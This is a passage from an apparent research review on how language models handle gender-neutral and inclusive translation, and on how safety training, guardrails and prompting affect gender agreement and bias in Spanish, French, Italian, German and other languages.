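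When three translators neutralised the same sentence, they all chose the same wording only 9 to 15 per cent of the time. A score that compares an output with a single reference would therefore penalise many good neutral translations. Savoldi and colleagues instead used GPT-4o to judge translations. It labelled a translation neutral only if every expression referring to a person was neutral. Its labels matched human labels for 92 per cent of 1,000 outputs.

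The study tested five open models from 2024 in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families, with 8 to 72 billion parameters. After seeing four examples, each model labelled the English sentence as gendered or neutral and then translated it accordingly. The models were good at labelling, with average F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.94, but much worse at neutral translation. When they labelled a sentence as neutral, they still gave it a gendered translation in many cases, often more than half of the time. The largest Qwen model did best overall, and was more consistent in Spanish and German than in Italian and Greek.

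An analysis of this Qwen model suggests why recognising an ambiguous sentence was not enough. The word "neutral" in the model's label contributed about equally to neutral and gendered translations. The examples and the guidelines on neutral wording contributed more. All five models were least accurate at neutral translation without the guidelines and the opening instruction describing the model as a specialist in neutral language. Users who simply ask for a translation should therefore expect fewer neutral results than these tests found.

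The amount of rewriting may explain some of the difference between languages. In the reference translations of the ambiguous sentences, Italian has about 2.9 gendered words per sentence and German 1.8, so an Italian translator has more to replace. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Spanish has about 2.6 and the models did better in it. Savoldi and colleagues suggest that German also benefits from wider use of inclusive language.

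### When the source settles the gender

If the source indicates that a person is a man or a woman, a neutral translation can lose that information. One mGeNTE sentence expresses trust that "the Commissioner" will promise that "he" will be vigilant. A German translator neutralised this with *das Kommissionsmitglied* ("the member of the Commission") and the neuter pronoun *es*. The German is grammatical, but it no longer shows that the Commissioner is a man. One Spanish version uses *la representación de la Comisión*, which can suggest a delegation rather than one person.

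The five models rarely made this mistake, consistently using the correct gendered forms when the English made the gender clear. This result is less impressive because the models favoured gendered forms in general, and a system that never used neutral wording would avoid the mistake altogether. The test can also miss a partial loss of gender, because the judge counts a whole sentence as gendered if it keeps a gendered pronoun, even when the translation neutralises another expression.

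Savoldi and colleagues edited the English sentences in mGeNTE so that everyone mentioned in a sentence needed the same kind of wording, either gendered or neutral. The dataset therefore does not test whether a model can use feminine forms for a minister and neutral wording for a colleague of unknown gender in the same sentence, which ordinary translation often requires.

Later work has not reported that newer systems solve the problem. In November 2026, Manna and colleagues wrote that state-of-the-art systems still struggle with neutral and non-binary translation, but the research they cite for this is from 2025.

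### Collective nouns in French

Collective nouns are one of the simplest ways to make a text neutral. In French, *le lectorat* ("the readership") can replace *les lecteurs* ("the readers"), and *l'armée* ("the army") can replace *les soldats*. The replacement nearly always changes the number as well as the noun, so it affects more words than a swap from masculine to feminine does:

| Version | French for "Avid readers fund the newspaper" |
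|---|---|
| Original | *Les lecteurs assidus financent le journal.* |
| Only the article and noun replaced | *Le lectorat assidus financent le journal.* |
| Correct | *Le lectorat assidu finance le journal.* |

*GeNRe*, by Doyen and Todirascu, describes a program that makes these replacements with a dictionary of 315 collective nouns. A parser finds the words that depend on the old noun, and a second tool inflects them to match the new one. With handwritten rules added, the parser found 83 per cent of the words that had to change, but 23 per cent of the words it selected should have stayed the same. The second tool, also with added rules, gave the correct form in 75 per cent of cases.

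Doyen and Todirascu tested the program on 500 sentences and found 169 errors of word form or agreement. A sentence could have several errors, so at most about a third of the sentences had any. Most of the errors were in adjectives and verbs. For example, *l'armée protestante* ("the Protestant army") kept the plural verb *restaient* ("remained") instead of the singular *restait*. Two small language models trained on the program's output made only slightly fewer such errors, 143 and 163.

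They also compared the output with their own neutral versions of the sentences, using BLEU:

| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Sentence left unchanged | 81.8 |
| Rules and dictionary | 92.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus, choosing its own collective nouns | 82.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus, given nouns from the dictionary | 93.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus, correcting the output of the rules | 85.3 |

Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, made far fewer agreement errors than the rules, but it needed the dictionary to find suitable nouns. When it chose the nouns itself, it often changed the meaning. In a sentence about a Swedish king's debt to the merchants of Lübeck, it replaced *aux marchands* ("to the merchants") with *au négoce* ("to the trade"). An automatic check by another language model found 238 such errors of meaning when Claude chose the nouns. When Doyen and Todirascu asked Claude only to correct the grammar of the rules'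 output, it sometimes restored the masculine, for example by changing *la rébellion cachée* ("the hidden rebellion") back to *les rebelles cachés* ("the hidden rebels").

Some losses of meaning come from the method itself. One of Doyen and Todirascu's own neutral versions replaces the members of the European Parliament responsible for agriculture with *le parlement européen*, which means the whole institution. Phrases that count people are even harder to neutralise. *L'un des auteurs* ("one of the authors") has no equivalent with *autorat* ("authorship"), because the collective noun can't be used to pick out one person. Before discussion, annotators agreed on only 55 per cent of the errors of meaning in sentences from Wikipedia and 27 per cent in those from the European Parliament.

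The program also replaces the masculine plurals in its dictionary without checking whether the text shows that the group is all men. If a novel made clear that all the soldiers in a regiment were men, the replacement *l'armée* would hide this. Neutral wording also may not change whom readers imagine. Doyen and Todirascu cite psychological research in which it counteracted the bias of the masculine less effectively than forms that make women visible.

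### What neutral adjectives cost

Sentences such as "I'm stubborn" require less rewriting, because the adjective may be the only word that reveals the speaker's gender. Dawkins and colleagues used them to test whether translation systems choose neutral words when gender is ambiguous. They compared how 21 systems from a 2024 competition translated from English into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic when the context made the described person's gender clear and when it did not.

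Many translations were neutral by chance, because some words, such as the Spanish adjective *arrogante*, have one form for both genders. On average, 39 per cent of the Spanish translations were neutral even when the context made the gender clear, compared with 19 per cent in Czech and Icelandic. These translations do not necessarily lose information, since a pronoun elsewhere in the sentence may show the person's gender.

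When "I" or "you" left the gender open, the share of neutral translations changed by no more than 3 percentage points in any system. Many systems used more masculine forms instead. Among the Spanish translations, the increase was largest in GPT-4's:

| Gender in the source | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 33% | 29% | 38% |
| Open | 56% | 6% | 37% |

A singular "they" produced a neutral response in only five combinations of system and language. The largest effect was in Claude 3.5's Icelandic translations, where the neutral share rose from 22 to 40 per cent. Most of the increase came from optional endings in brackets, which cover only men and women and so are not strictly neutral.

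Dawkins and colleagues warn that forcing a translation to be neutral can make it less coherent and less faithful to the source. They did not measure this cost, but the translations they list for "fit" show how much it varies:

| Strategy | Spanish | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An adjective with one form | *fuerte* | Means "strong" |
| A phrase without agreement | *en forma* | Almost none, as it means "in shape" |
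| The English word | *fit* | Leaves the word untranslated |
| Both endings | *musculos(o/a)* | Means "muscular", and the spelling is not standard |

The best choice here is *en forma*, which is ordinary Spanish and keeps the meaning. Other adjectives may have no such equivalent, so the translator must choose between a gendered word and a less accurate one.

This creates a dilemma about when to use neutral wording. If a system uses it only when the source is ambiguous, people the source describes in neutral terms, including many non-binary people, may receive poorer translations than men and women do. If the system uses it for everyone, quality is more equal, but the translation may lose gender information from the source.

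### New endings and pronouns

In a doctoral thesis at the University of Trento, Piergentili distinguishes conservative approaches, which rely on standard words, from innovative ones, which represent non-binary people explicitly. The innovative forms include new word endings, such as the Spanish *-e*, and neopronouns (newly created pronouns), such as the English "ey" and "em".

Lauscher and colleagues reported in 2023 that commercial translation systems failed to handle neopronouns. Language models can produce some of the new forms but rarely do so unprompted. Only four of the 21 systems that Dawkins and colleagues studied used new or combined endings, usually for less than 2 per cent of the ambiguous adjectives. Nearly all of these endings combined the masculine and the feminine. The one exception was Dubformer, which wrote "@" in place of *o* or *a* in Spanish.

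Researchers have begun to build tests for new endings. Neo-GATE, from 2024, has 841 entries for translation from English into Italian, and FairTranslate, from 2025, has 2,418 for French. Savoldi and colleagues point out that FairTranslate's sentences vary little and that it relies on standard metrics such as COMET, which can favour masculine forms. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are better than standard models at replacing binary forms with non-binary ones, but no more consistent within a sentence.

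Consistency matters because a new ending has to work in every word that agrees with the person. An evaluator who marks all unfamiliar forms as errors cannot tell whether a system has broken the grammar or followed a convention that some readers reject:

| Output | Does it follow a convention throughout? | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| *Las alumnas están cansados.* | No, the adjective does not match | Ungrammatical |
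| *L'armée restaient.* | No, the verb is plural | Ungrammatical |
| *Les alumnes están cansados.* | No, only the article and noun have the new ending | Wrong under both the old and the new convention |
| *Les alumnes están cansades.* | Yes | The ending is not standard Spanish |
| A neuter adjective for a person in Czech | Yes, if the related words are neuter too | The neuter does not usually apply to people |

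The first three rows contain mistakes, whatever the reader thinks of inclusive language. Whether the last two are acceptable depends on the audience, so a publisher can allow or reject them in its style guide.

Polish shows how hard it can be to teach a model such a convention. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) describes training the Polish model Bielik-11B on inclusive Polish. The 2,488 human-written examples, all from European legal texts, were enough to improve translation from inclusive Polish into English. But they were too few and too similar for good translation into inclusive Polish, which requires the model to produce the inclusive forms itself. BLEU and chrF scores did not capture the inclusive changes, so they could not show whether the model had inflected the new forms correctly.

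## Safety training, guardrails and prompts

A base model only continues text. Developers turn it into a chat assistant by fine-tuning it on example answers and then preference tuning it on answers that people or another model have rated. Safety training uses the same methods to discourage harmful or biased answers. Developers can also add guardrails, which are standing instructions in the prompt or filters on the output, and users can add their own instructions.

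Much of this material is in English, and it could change gender forms in Spanish in several ways:

| Route | Possible effect on the model | Possible Spanish output |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on English text | It forgets some Spanish agreement | *El puerta* for "the door" |
| Ratings that favour women in male-dominated jobs | It uses feminine forms too freely | *La doctora* for a doctor whom the source calls "he" |
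| Ratings that favour neutral English such as "they" | It avoids gendered words even when the gender is known | *Esa persona* ("that person") for "the actress" |
| An instruction to use neutral wording | It changes a noun but not the words that agree with it | *El alumnado están cansados* for "the students are tired" |
| A filter against stereotypes | It blocks a sentence that is true to the source | No *enfermera* for a nurse who is a woman |

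Only the first and fourth rows contain grammatical errors. The others lose or change information about a person, often in perfectly good Spanish.

### Alignment in nine languages

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with four chat models built on them. They also identified the languages in some of the fine-tuning data. The data for one chat model, Tülu, was 86.9 per cent English, 0.93 per cent German and 0.69 per cent Russian, although its developers had meant it to be English. UltraChat, the fine-tuning data for another chat model, Zephyr, was 99.9 per cent English, with 65 German and 13 Russian examples among about 1.46 million.

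Training on mostly English data did not generally make the models worse in other languages. Ryan and colleagues tested nine languages, including Arabic and Russian. Reading comprehension improved significantly in most of them and never fell significantly. When the task was to extract an answer from a passage, Tülu and a third model, Starling, improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. All four chat models got worse in Bengali, which had 71 examples in Tülu's data and none in UltraChat, so the small non-English share of the data seems to matter.

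In one task the model picks a letter from A to D, and in the other it copies words from a passage, so neither tests inflection. A model could answer every Russian question correctly and still put the wrong ending on a verb when writing its own sentence.

### Stereotypes after instruction tuning

Rowe and colleagues used Google Translate to build EuroGEST, a set of sentences for measuring stereotypes in English and 29 other European languages. It covers 16 stereotypes, such as that women are emotional and that men are leaders. Some sentences show the speaker's gender, as in Slovak, where "I am emotional" is *Som emotívny* for a man and *Som emotívna* for a woman. Where a sentence does not show gender, the researchers add a frame such as "he said" or "she said".

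For each pair, they calculate the average log probability per token of the masculine version, *ℓ*ₘ, and of the feminine version, *ℓ*_f. The masculine score is

*r* = 1 / (1 + exp(*ℓ*_f − *ℓ*ₘ)).

A score of 0.5 means the model assigns both versions the same probability. If *ℓ*ₘ is −2.0 and *ℓ*_f is −2.4, the score is about 0.60. The published formula swaps the two terms, which would make it a feminine score, but the description and results fit this version. The stereotype rate *g* is the average score on masculine stereotypes divided by the average on feminine ones. If those averages are 0.60 and 0.50, *g* is 1.2. A model without these stereotypes would have a *g* of 1.

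Rowe and colleagues tested 24 models. Instruction tuning did not consistently reduce the stereotype rate, and some tuned models had a higher rate than their base models. Within every model family, larger models had higher rates, and models generally stereotyped more in the languages they officially supported. Rowe and colleagues suggest that a model that learns a language better also learns its stereotypes better.

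EuroGEST measures which gendered form a model considers more probable. It includes no ungrammatical alternatives, so a higher rate doesn't mean worse grammar. For example, both the masculine and feminine versions of "I am emotional" are correct Slovak because the speaker's gender is unspecified.

### Guardrails against misgendering

Sitaram and colleagues wrote guardrails for 42 languages and dialects to stop models from referring to people by the wrong gender. They started from Microsoft's style guides for inclusive writing and asked ten native speakers of each language to rate their agreement with the guide from 1 to 5. The average was 4.2, compared with 4.7 for English. Spanish also scored 4.7, but the German guide scored 3.7 in Germany and the Hebrew guide scored 3.4.

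Many objections concerned grammar. Croatian and Spanish speakers warned that neutral wording could produce ungrammatical sentences. A Hebrew speaker rejected both dots and dashes between endings, and a Russian speaker found plural pronouns for one person very unnatural. Greek and Ukrainian speakers, by contrast, reported growing use of generic terms and constructions that avoid masculine words.

The researchers revised the rules to reflect these comments. The German guardrail recommends neutral nouns such as those ending in *-kraft* or *-personal*, and allows the gender asterisk only if the user has already used it. For a real person, it tells the model to use the pronouns that person prefers.

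They tested the guardrails on summaries of meetings, in four steps:

1. GPT-4o wrote transcripts for 20 invented meetings in each language. The instructions gave each participant a gender or said that it should remain unclear.
2. GPT-4o checked the transcripts, and native speakers corrected them.
3. GPT-4o summarised each transcript with and without the guardrail for that language.
4. Three native speakers per language judged the summaries, in a selection of 27 languages.

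A gender assumption meant giving someone a gender that the transcript left open. A gender mistake meant contradicting a gender that the transcript established. The average results were:

| Human judgement | Without guardrails | With guardrails | Share of languages that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a gender assumption | 70% | 24% | 96% |
| Summaries with a gender mistake | 26% | 14% | 54% |
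| Quality, from 0 to 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 65% |

The guardrails worked well against assumptions, but their effect on mistakes was uneven. Mistakes fell considerably in Arabic, Czech, Welsh and Korean, but rose slightly in Spanish, Dutch, Hungarian and Ukrainian. The increase in Russian was slight according to the main text but very large according to a figure caption. With only 20 summaries per language, one extra faulty summary adds five percentage points, so the small increases could be due to chance.

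A large increase in errors in Russian would be a real drawback. Russian marks gender on past-tense verbs, so the model often has to choose a gendered form even in a summary without pronouns. A rule that discourages feminine nouns could lead the model to use masculine nouns, and then masculine verbs, for a woman. Sitaram and colleagues do not analyse the errors, so this explanation is a guess.

The prompt probably exaggerated the problem that the guardrails solved. Both versions, with and without guardrails, included an instruction to begin by naming all participants and specifying their gender, which encourages GPT-4o to guess when someone's gender is unclear. The version with guardrails also included a general instruction to avoid gender mistakes and assumptions. It is unclear how much the rules for each language added, because that general instruction was not tested alone.

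### Would quality ratings reveal agreement errors?

Judges were told to give the top quality score only to fluent, grammatical summaries, but also to ignore every form of misgendering. These instructions conflict for a sentence like *la doctora está cansado*, where the masculine adjective is both a grammatical error, which should lower the score, and misgendering, which should not.

The scale is also too coarse to detect occasional errors. A judge who finds one wrong ending in an otherwise excellent summary may still give it 2 points. The average rise from 1.7 to 1.8 is equivalent to one summary in ten improving by a point. Better coverage of the meeting could produce that rise even if grammatical agreement got slightly worse. Quality fell slightly in Dutch and Hungarian, where gender mistakes rose, but it is unclear from the scores whether grammar was the reason.

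Automatic judges were even less informative. GPT-4o's quality ratings agreed with human ratings barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement). For gender mistakes, kappa was 0.14, and GPT-4o's ratings showed improvements in Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian, although people had found more mistakes in those languages. When comparing the quality of two summaries, GPT-4o tended to choose the first.

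Translation quality scores can miss errors that change how many people a text seems to mention. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) describes a test in which the reader counts the people a text mentions. One English text refers twice to "the architect", using "her" both times, so it describes one person. If a translation made one of those pronouns masculine, a reader might count two architects. In translations into Arabic, Russian and Romanian, high quality scores did not correspond to high accuracy in counting people.

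### Prompting a translator

Instructions can also help a model to use the gender cues in a sentence. Sant, Escolano and colleagues (2024), in *The power of Prompts*, tried this with Llama 2 7B Chat, translating from English into Spanish and Catalan. Every prompt contained five example translations. Some used ordinary text, some used sentences from MuST-SHE, and others used invented sentences with two people and a pronoun, like those in WinoMT. The invented examples included more women and more people in jobs that go against stereotypes. Gender accuracy on WinoMT is in per cent:

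| Prompt | Spanish accuracy | Spanish ΔG | Catalan accuracy | Catalan ΔG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 53.3 | 23.7 | 46.4 | 25.9 |
| MuST-SHE examples | 49.9 | 27.3 | 46.9 | 21.2 |
| MuST-SHE examples and an explanation of gender bias | 50.6 | 23.9 | 46.9 | 19.3 |
| Invented examples | 49.8 | 24.3 | 46.6 | 15.6 |
| Invented examples with detailed reasoning | 60.6 | 12.9 | 55.2 | 9.1 |
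| Invented examples with short reasoning | 65.0 | 9.7 | 58.8 | 8.4 |

Accuracy rose only when the examples in the prompt spelled out intermediate steps before the translation, and a short outline of those steps worked better than a detailed one. Explaining the problem or giving better examples without the steps did not help. These results suggest that the model had trouble connecting the pronoun to the right person. In Spanish, the F1 score rose from 41.6 to 63.6 for women and from 65.3 to 73.3 for men, so the prompt did more than replace masculine forms with feminine ones.

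Sant and colleagues also measured translation quality on general text. COMET scores are multiplied by 100:

| System | Spanish accuracy | Spanish BLEU | Spanish COMET | Catalan accuracy | Catalan BLEU | Catalan COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base model | 53.1 | 23.5 | 84.5 | 48.0 | 32.9 | 84.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, ordinary examples | 53.3 | 22.9 | 84.2 | 46.4 | 29.9 | 82.5 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, best prompt | 65.0 | 21.8 | 82.8 | 58.8 | 28.4 | 81.4 |
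| NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model | 67.2 | 27.7 | 85.8 | 60.9 | 38.6 | 86.3 |

The best prompt raised gender accuracy by about 12 points in both languages but lowered BLEU by 1.1 points in Spanish and 1.5 in Catalan. A developer could probably avoid much of this loss by using the prompt only for sentences that mention people, though Sant and colleagues did not try this. NLLB-200 was still better on every measure.

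The first two rows also give a rare comparison of gender accuracy before and after chat training, which for Llama 2 included preference tuning on human ratings. Accuracy hardly changed in Spanish and fell slightly in Catalan, where BLEU fell by three points. General chat training therefore did not improve this model's use of pronouns. Instruction tuning for translation had a larger effect in the English–Italian tests by Manna and colleagues, raising accuracy for women but lowering it for men.

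Written guidelines also helped in Savoldi and colleagues' 2025 tests of gender-neutral translation, but a prompt's effect depends on the model's training. Scholz and colleagues' 2026 results for Llama 3.1 suggest that a prompt that works on a chat model may stop working after a developer trains that model to translate better.

Newer assistants can still ignore a clear gender cue. In July 2026, ChatGPT again used the feminine form for a male housekeeper in an Italian translation for Manna and colleagues, though one example can't show how often this happens.

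### Overshooting

Training against stereotypes can also make a model overcorrect. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) gave three OpenAI models English phrases in the style of a schoolchild and asked them to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. They used 20 pairs of phrases, such as one about ballet lessons and one about football practice, and presented each phrase in ten separate chats.

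Fulgu and Capraro scored how far the answers departed from the stereotype. A score of 0 means that the model always followed it, and 1 means that it always chose the opposite gender:

| Model | Phrases associated with girls | Phrases associated with boys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The models often described girls who liked football or the colour blue, but rarely boys who liked ballet or pink. Fulgu and Capraro attribute this to human feedback during post-training, partly because GPT-3.5 sometimes gave diversity as a reason when they questioned its answers. They did not test the base models, and a model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence of what caused it.

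Most of these answers are not mistakes, because girls play football too. The exceptions are answers to a control phrase in which the writer's self-portrait shows "a boy". GPT-3.5 still made the writer a girl in nine cases out of ten and GPT-4o did so in most, while GPT-4 never did. All three models followed the more direct cues "clever boy" and "little prince".

If the same thing happened in Spanish, the boy might write *estoy cansada* ("I am tired", feminine) instead of *estoy cansado*. The sentence would be grammatical but would contradict the source. The experiment is therefore a reason to check whether a debiased system uses feminine forms for men. It could not test whether adjectives would stop agreeing with nouns, because the models only had to name a gender and English adjectives do not change with gender.

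Imagining a writer is also a different task from translating. The evidence suggests that models use too many masculine forms when they translate. GPT-5 favoured them in Murillo and colleagues' Spanish and French tests, despite its safety training. A preference for girls in one English task evidently does not guarantee that a model will favour feminine forms in other languages.

### The missing comparison

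None of these studies compares grammatical agreement before and after safety training. The closest evidence is the drop in gender agreement that Jumelet and colleagues found in the chat version of Gemma 3, but any part of the model's post-training could have caused the drop.

Manna and colleagues checked whether articles matched their nouns. In TowerInstruct's Italian translations, they matched in 99.9 per cent of masculine cases but only 94.8 per cent of feminine ones. The overall figure of 97.4 per cent obscures most of this difference, so the results need to be separated by gender. The check covered only 57 to 70 per cent of translations, depending on the model and language, and did not include the base models.

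Tests of new debiasing methods can also fail to show whether the methods affect grammatical accuracy in gendered languages. In *Acmite*, Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested their method for bias only in English and did not test translation. They checked for side effects using science questions, arithmetic and everyday physical reasoning, none of which would reveal an article with the wrong gender in Spanish.

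A direct test would start with one base model and make two chat versions of it. Both would receive the same general training and the same amount of additional training in the same mix of languages, but only one would receive safety examples. Researchers would then test all three models in languages such as Spanish, German, Czech and Hebrew:

1. Compare the probabilities of correct and incorrect phrases, such as *la puerta* and *el puerta*, for people and for things.
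2. Have the models write and translate whole sentences, and check every article, adjective, participle and verb that must agree.
3. Include men and women whose gender the source makes clear, in stereotypical and anti-stereotypical jobs.
4. Count masculine, feminine and neutral forms where the source leaves gender open.
5. Repeat the tests with no guardrail, an English guardrail and one written by native speakers.

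The second step matters because chat models are built for conversation, and a lower probability for an isolated phrase may not lead to errors in their answers. To detect a rise in errors from 2 to 3 per cent, with the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, researchers would need about 3,800 phrases for each model if the samples were independent. They could use fewer by giving every model the same phrases.

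The pattern of errors would show what had changed:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More errors with both people and things, only in the version with safety examples | Safety training weakened agreement in general |
| More errors only with people, only in that version | Safety training disturbed the link between a person's gender and the word endings |
| More feminine or neutral forms for open cases, with correct agreement | Safety training changed the model's preferences but not its grammar |
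| Equally many new errors in both chat versions | The other training caused the damage |
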